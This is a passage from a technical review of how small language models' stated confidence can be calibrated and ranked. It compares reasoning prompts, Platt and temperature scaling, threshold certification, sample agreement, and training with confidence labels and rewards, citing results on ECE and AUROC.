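The study reports AUROC but not ECE, and the model remained overconfident. With reasoning, it answered about 63% of the questions correctly, and its mean confidence was about 95% in right answers and 80% in wrong ones. Its overall mean confidence was therefore about 89%, or 26 percentage points above its accuracy, so its ECE must have been at least about 0.26.

Two features of the design probably increased the benefit. The comparison condition made a reasoning-trained model answer without reasoning, which it wasn't trained to do. The prompt also told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so the gain combines the effects of reasoning about the answer and reasoning about the confidence.

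#### Different tasks and different targets

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Lacombe and colleagues compared the model's labels with experts' labels, while the other two studies compared the model's confidence with the correctness of its answers. Mei and colleagues found that ECE fell where reasoning improved accuracy and rose on hard factual questions, where reasoning improved accuracy little. Podolak and Verma found better AUROC on factual questions, but AUROC can improve while ECE worsens, as happened with text-only Qwen2.5.

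Podolak and Verma found that confidence in wrong answers fell with more reasoning, while Mei and colleagues found that it rose on questions the models never got right. The studies may disagree because they started from different amounts of reasoning. Podolak and Verma began with none and saw most of the gain in the first few hundred tokens, whereas in Mei and colleagues' study, o3-mini and Claude were already reasoning at the lowest setting. Yoon and colleagues likewise found no reliable benefit from extending chains of thought that a model had already finished.

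None of the three studies varied the length of a small model's reasoning. The closest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues' results on science questions, where longer chains correlated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. ECE stayed roughly level up to 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly for the 14B and 32B models. Harder questions could explain both the extra length and the extra error.

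## How can a small model that reasons be made to give usable confidence?

The easiest remedies to apply change only the prompt, either by showing the model examples of exploratory reasoning or by presenting the model's answer as if the user had given it. In the studies reviewed here, researchers have not tried either on a small model's written reasoning. Other remedies need labelled questions, extra computing time or further training, and researchers have tested all of these on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

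### Rescaling the score with labelled examples

For recalibration, Shen used 200 labelled questions from each task. The two main methods first convert a confidence *c* to log-odds, which are 0 at a confidence of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ converts log-odds back to a confidence. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number *T*, while Platt scaling multiplies them by a slope *a* and adds a constant *b*:

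$$\hat{c}_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \hat{c}_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

A stated confidence of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.75, and a temperature of 100 lowers it to 0.505. No temperature can lower it below 0.5, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive temperature gives a positive result. Platt scaling can lower it further. For example, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −2, it turns 0.90 into 0.29.

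Small models often need a larger adjustment than temperature scaling can make. Suppose a model always states a confidence above 0.5 but gets fewer than half of its answers right. Temperature scaling leaves its mean confidence above 0.5. ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so it must stay above 0.5 minus the accuracy. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of ARC-Challenge questions right, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE down to 0.245. Its ECE was 0.687 before recalibration, 0.262 with temperature scaling and 0.030 with Platt scaling.

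In eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task, the best temperature was 100, the top of the search range. Shen writes that ECE in these eight cases came within one percentage point of the floor. The published results show this for only five, with the other three 1.5 to 3 points above the floor. All eight are still consistent with the proof. Platt scaling reduced ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations and left it between 0.015 and 0.116 in all of them. The exception, Qwen2.5 14B on ARC, was already well calibrated.

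Platt scaling does not change AUROC when *a* is positive, as it was in all 22 fits, because a strictly increasing function keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. After recalibration, Gemma 3 1B still has an AUROC of 0.516 on ARC, and its confidence must be close to 0.25 for nearly every answer. In the clinic, these scores would correctly send almost every question to the nurse, but they would not help anyone find the quarter of answers that are right.

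Shen used only direct prompts, but the formulas work for any score. Reasoning might make recalibration easier in two ways, though no study here has tested either. If it raises accuracy above 50%, the floor on temperature scaling no longer matters. And when answer-token probabilities bunch up near 1 after reasoning, converting them to log-odds spreads them out again. For example, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 have log-odds of 6.9 and 9.2, and Platt scaling could use that difference to give the two answers clearly different confidence.

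### How many models earned a threshold

A threshold can look safe on 200 questions by chance. Shen therefore counted the errors among the accepted answers and calculated a 95% confidence upper limit on the true error rate. This limit is stricter than it would be for a single threshold, because the procedure tries many thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most answers. Shen certified a threshold for a model only if the limit was within the chosen error budget.

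With a budget of 20% errors, three of the 22 combinations earned one:

| Model and task | Answers accepted | Errors among accepted test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

For the last of these, the threshold was a rescaled confidence of 0.702. In one example, the model answered a legal question about domestic violence incorrectly, with a stated confidence of 0.90. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.696, so the question went to a person.

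With an error budget of 10%, the procedure found no valid threshold for any combination, partly because there were so few labelled questions. If it considers 20 thresholds and accepts all 200 answers, the upper limit on the error rate stays below 10% only if at most eight answers are wrong. A model with a true error rate of 8% would meet the budget, but it would typically get about 16 answers wrong, so 200 questions are too few to prove that it does.

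The certificate also assumes that future questions resemble the labelled ones. Shen tested what happens when they don't by applying thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA for five models. All five exceeded the 20% error budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 96% of its answers and got about half of them wrong. Fitting a temperature separately for each task reduced Gemma 3 12B's error rate from 32.6% to 20.9%, though it then accepted only 35% of its answers. It didn't help Llama, whose confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

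A threshold probably also needs refitting when the prompt changes, because a reasoning prompt, like a new task, can change both accuracy and confidence. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made text-only Qwen2.5's "certain" answers less reliable, so a rule to accept them all would have become less safe on the same questions. No study here fitted a threshold under a direct prompt and tested it under a reasoning prompt, so the need to refit is an inference.

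### Combining stated confidence with a second sample

Better ranking needs new information, and a second sample is one source of it. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, combined stated confidence with sample agreement:

$$\text{combined score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{agreement} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean stated confidence}.$$

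The mean stated confidence covers only the samples that gave the most common answer. If two samples agree and both state 0.9, the score is 0.95. If they disagree, the software picks one at random and agreement is 0.5. The score is then 0.70 if the chosen sample states 0.9. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so stated confidence is needed to rank answers with the same agreement.

The tests covered three reasoning-trained models on 17 tasks. The table gives AUROC for the only small one, an 8B model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

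| Tasks | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.779 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.906 |
| Science and technology | 0.744 | 0.780 | 0.761 | 0.808 | 0.819 |
| Humanities | 0.689 | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.765 |

On average, the combined score from two samples ranked answers better than either score alone from eight. On law questions, however, agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.654 for the combined score from two. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both scores were included. Asking the model to reread and judge its reasoning worked little better than asking it for a confidence number.

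Del and colleagues did not measure ECE. Their combined score isn't meant to be a probability, so users would still need labelled examples to rescale it. They also did not test instruction-tuned models with a reasoning prompt. Such models may gain less, since reasoning made sample agreement a worse guide to errors for some of the small vision models in Byun and colleagues' tests.

### Reasoning only when the direct answer looks doubtful

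If a model's reasoning can be switched on and off, software can first ask for a direct answer and call for reasoning only when confidence in that answer is low. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested this on seven sets of questions with four confidence scores: stated confidence, P(True), the average probability of the answer's tokens (as perplexity), and the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. They used 10% of the questions to choose a threshold that would save as many tokens as possible while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with always reasoning.

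| Model | Best score | Questions that got reasoning | Accuracy change | Tokens saved per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | P(True) | 91% | −0.7 points | 87 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Margin | 68% | −0.8 points | 65 |
| Qwen3 32B | P(True) | 74% | −1.0 points | 171 |

The benefit was smallest for the 8B model. Always reasoning used 1,265 more tokens per question than answering directly, so saving 87 tokens removed only 7% of the extra. The model's stated confidence did not help, because the chosen threshold sent every question to reasoning. Across all thresholds, none of the four scores consistently beat choosing at random which questions to reason about.

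P(True) was somewhat informative at the chosen threshold. Skipping reasoning on the 9% of questions it selected lowered the 8B model's accuracy by 0.7 points, whereas skipping a random 9% would have lowered it by about two. But a perfect gate, which uses reasoning only when the direct answer is wrong, would have used it on 42% of questions. With P(True), the model also reasoned through questions it had already answered correctly, and these made up about half of all questions.

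This method doesn't improve ECE or AUROC. It depends on direct answers' confidence already having a good AUROC, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found lower AUROC in the 8B model than in the two larger ones. It also produces a mixture of direct and reasoned answers, which would probably need separate recalibration because reasoning can change what a given confidence score means.

### Training on confidence labels

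Unlike rescaling, training can improve ranking, but it requires thousands of questions with checkable answers. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, tested a simple version on two small instruction-tuned models. They had each model reason through every GSM8K training question ten times. If seven of the ten answers were right, the confidence label for that question was 70. They then trained the model to write this number after its reasoning and answer, but did not train it on the reasoning or answer text.

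| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.506 → 0.813 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.496 → 0.630 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Challenge | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.539 → 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.496 → 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH-500 | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.599 → 0.603 |
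| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ARC-Challenge | 52.1% → 56.8% | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.541 → 0.616 |

Both measures improved in all six cases, including on the two benchmarks not used in training. This is the best evidence that a model under 4 billion parameters can learn to give useful confidence after reasoning. For Qwen on MATH-500, however, almost all of the improvement was in ECE.

Some of the fall in ECE came from better answers. On MATH-500, Llama's accuracy rose by 15 points, which could account for about half of its fall in ECE. The trained models also wrote longer reasoning, and about 20% of Llama's GSM8K responses contained a self-check, up from under 1.5% before training.

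A control experiment suggests that lower ECE alone is weak evidence that a model has learned to judge its answers. When Jang and colleagues trained Llama on randomly assigned labels, its ECE on GSM8K was near 0.11, roughly half its value before training and only about 0.05 higher than with the correct labels. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore did not require the labels to match the questions. Jang and colleagues don't report AUROC for this control, which would show whether better ranking required the correct labels.

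### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can train confidence as well as correctness if the reward depends on both. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that can be written as

$$R = y - (p - y)^2,$$

where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is

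$$q\,(2p - p^2) + (1-q)(-p^2) = q^2 - (p - q)^2.$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *p*, equals its chance of being right, *q*. If that chance is 60%, stating 0.60 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 0.95 gives about 0.24. The highest possible average reward, *q*², increases with *q*, so the model still benefits from giving better answers.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and tested it on five sets of factual questions. Before training, the model gave a confidence above 0.5 to 88.5% of its wrong answers. After training, that share fell to 3.2%, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. The trained model's ECE was between 0.036 and 0.133 across the paper's tests.

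The published ECE before training is too low. In one test it is 0.383, but mean confidence was 0.869 and accuracy was 0.345, so ECE must have been at least 0.52, the difference between them. The reward therefore helped more than the paper reports. The same error may affect the paper's comparison with temperature scaling, for which it reports an ECE of 0.185.

The paper gives no AUROC for stated confidence, but confidence seems to have separated right answers from wrong ones better after training. The model's mean confidence was 0.09 higher in right answers than in wrong ones before training, and 0.16 to 0.36 higher afterward, depending on the questions.

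In a separate version, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning, with the largest penalty for a wrong answer without the marker. The trained model flagged 82% of its wrong answers, up from 46%, but also 36% of its right ones, up from 3%. If an answer with the marker counts as confidence 0 and one without it as confidence 1, the paper's averages imply that ECE fell from about 0.45 to 0.23, while AUROC hardly changed, from 0.71 to 0.73.

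Even so, both signals helped in deciding when to search for documents. The original model matched the reference answer on 25.9% of questions without searching and on 28.4% when it searched for every question. A model trained on stated confidence reached 41.6% while searching for only 48% of questions. Using the marker instead gave 40.9%, with searches for 61% of questions.

#### Confidence before and after reasoning

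A model can estimate its chance of success from the question alone, then revise the estimate after seeing its own answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B and a 30B model to state both estimates. They rewarded the first for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second for predicting whether that particular answer was right. Both rewards used squared error, and a third rewarded correct answers. The training questions were all maths problems with numerical answers.

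The table gives results for the later number, before and after this training.

| Questions | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (BigMathDigits) | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
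| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

The maths results look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report. In the other three rows, which are a fairer test, ECE always fell and AUROC rose in all but one. On GPQA, the 7B model's confidence was much better calibrated but no better at picking out errors. Platt scaling could have achieved the same result with labelled GPQA questions.

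Rewarding only correct answers did not help calibration. On GPQA, it raised the 7B model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.609 and left AUROC at 0.503. Another comparison method, which asked for confidence only before the reasoning, gave the 30B model an excellent ECE of 0.023 on maths but lowered its AUROC from 0.609 to 0.508. The model had apparently learned its average accuracy and stated a confidence close to it every time.

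After this training, reasoning moved the 7B model's confidence in the right direction, but only modestly. Outside maths, once the model had reasoned and answered, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

### Why a reward may need labels first

A reward can only reinforce numbers that the model actually writes. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B and two other reasoning-trained models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. They showed mathematically why this slows learning. If the model writes the confidence value *c*ᵢ with probability πᵢ, the training signal for that value is

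$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where *u*ᵢ is the expected reward for writing *c*ᵢ and *J* is the model's current average reward. If a hard question deserves a confidence of 0.3 but the model writes 0.3 only once in a thousand responses, the push towards 0.3 is multiplied by 0.001.

To fix this, they train the model on confidence labels before using the reward. They sample 50 responses to each question and label each one with the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness, scored as 1 or 0. If 60% of the responses are right, a right answer gets 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. They then select equal numbers of examples for each label, so that the model trains on low confidence as often as high. The model learns to state confidence from all the responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

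They tested Qwen3 8B on eight maths benchmarks and eight sets of other questions, with the squared-error reward given above.

| Training | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Labels only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Labels, then reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

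Outside maths, training on labels alone nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC. The model became less confident overall, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the reward reversed the drop in AUROC and reduced ECE further.

Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not improve during a training run with the reward alone, but in their final results, reward-only training gave a higher AUROC than no training on both groups of questions. Starting with labels still helped with all five reward methods they tried. It also helped a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, which had an average ECE of 0.125 and an AUROC of 0.740 with labels and reward, compared with 0.234 and 0.705 with the reward alone.

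Even the best version of Qwen3 8B had an ECE of 0.182 outside maths. A clinic could probably reduce that by applying Platt scaling with a few hundred of its own labelled questions, but this would not change the model's AUROC. The clinic should therefore give more weight to AUROC than to ECE when choosing between trained models.
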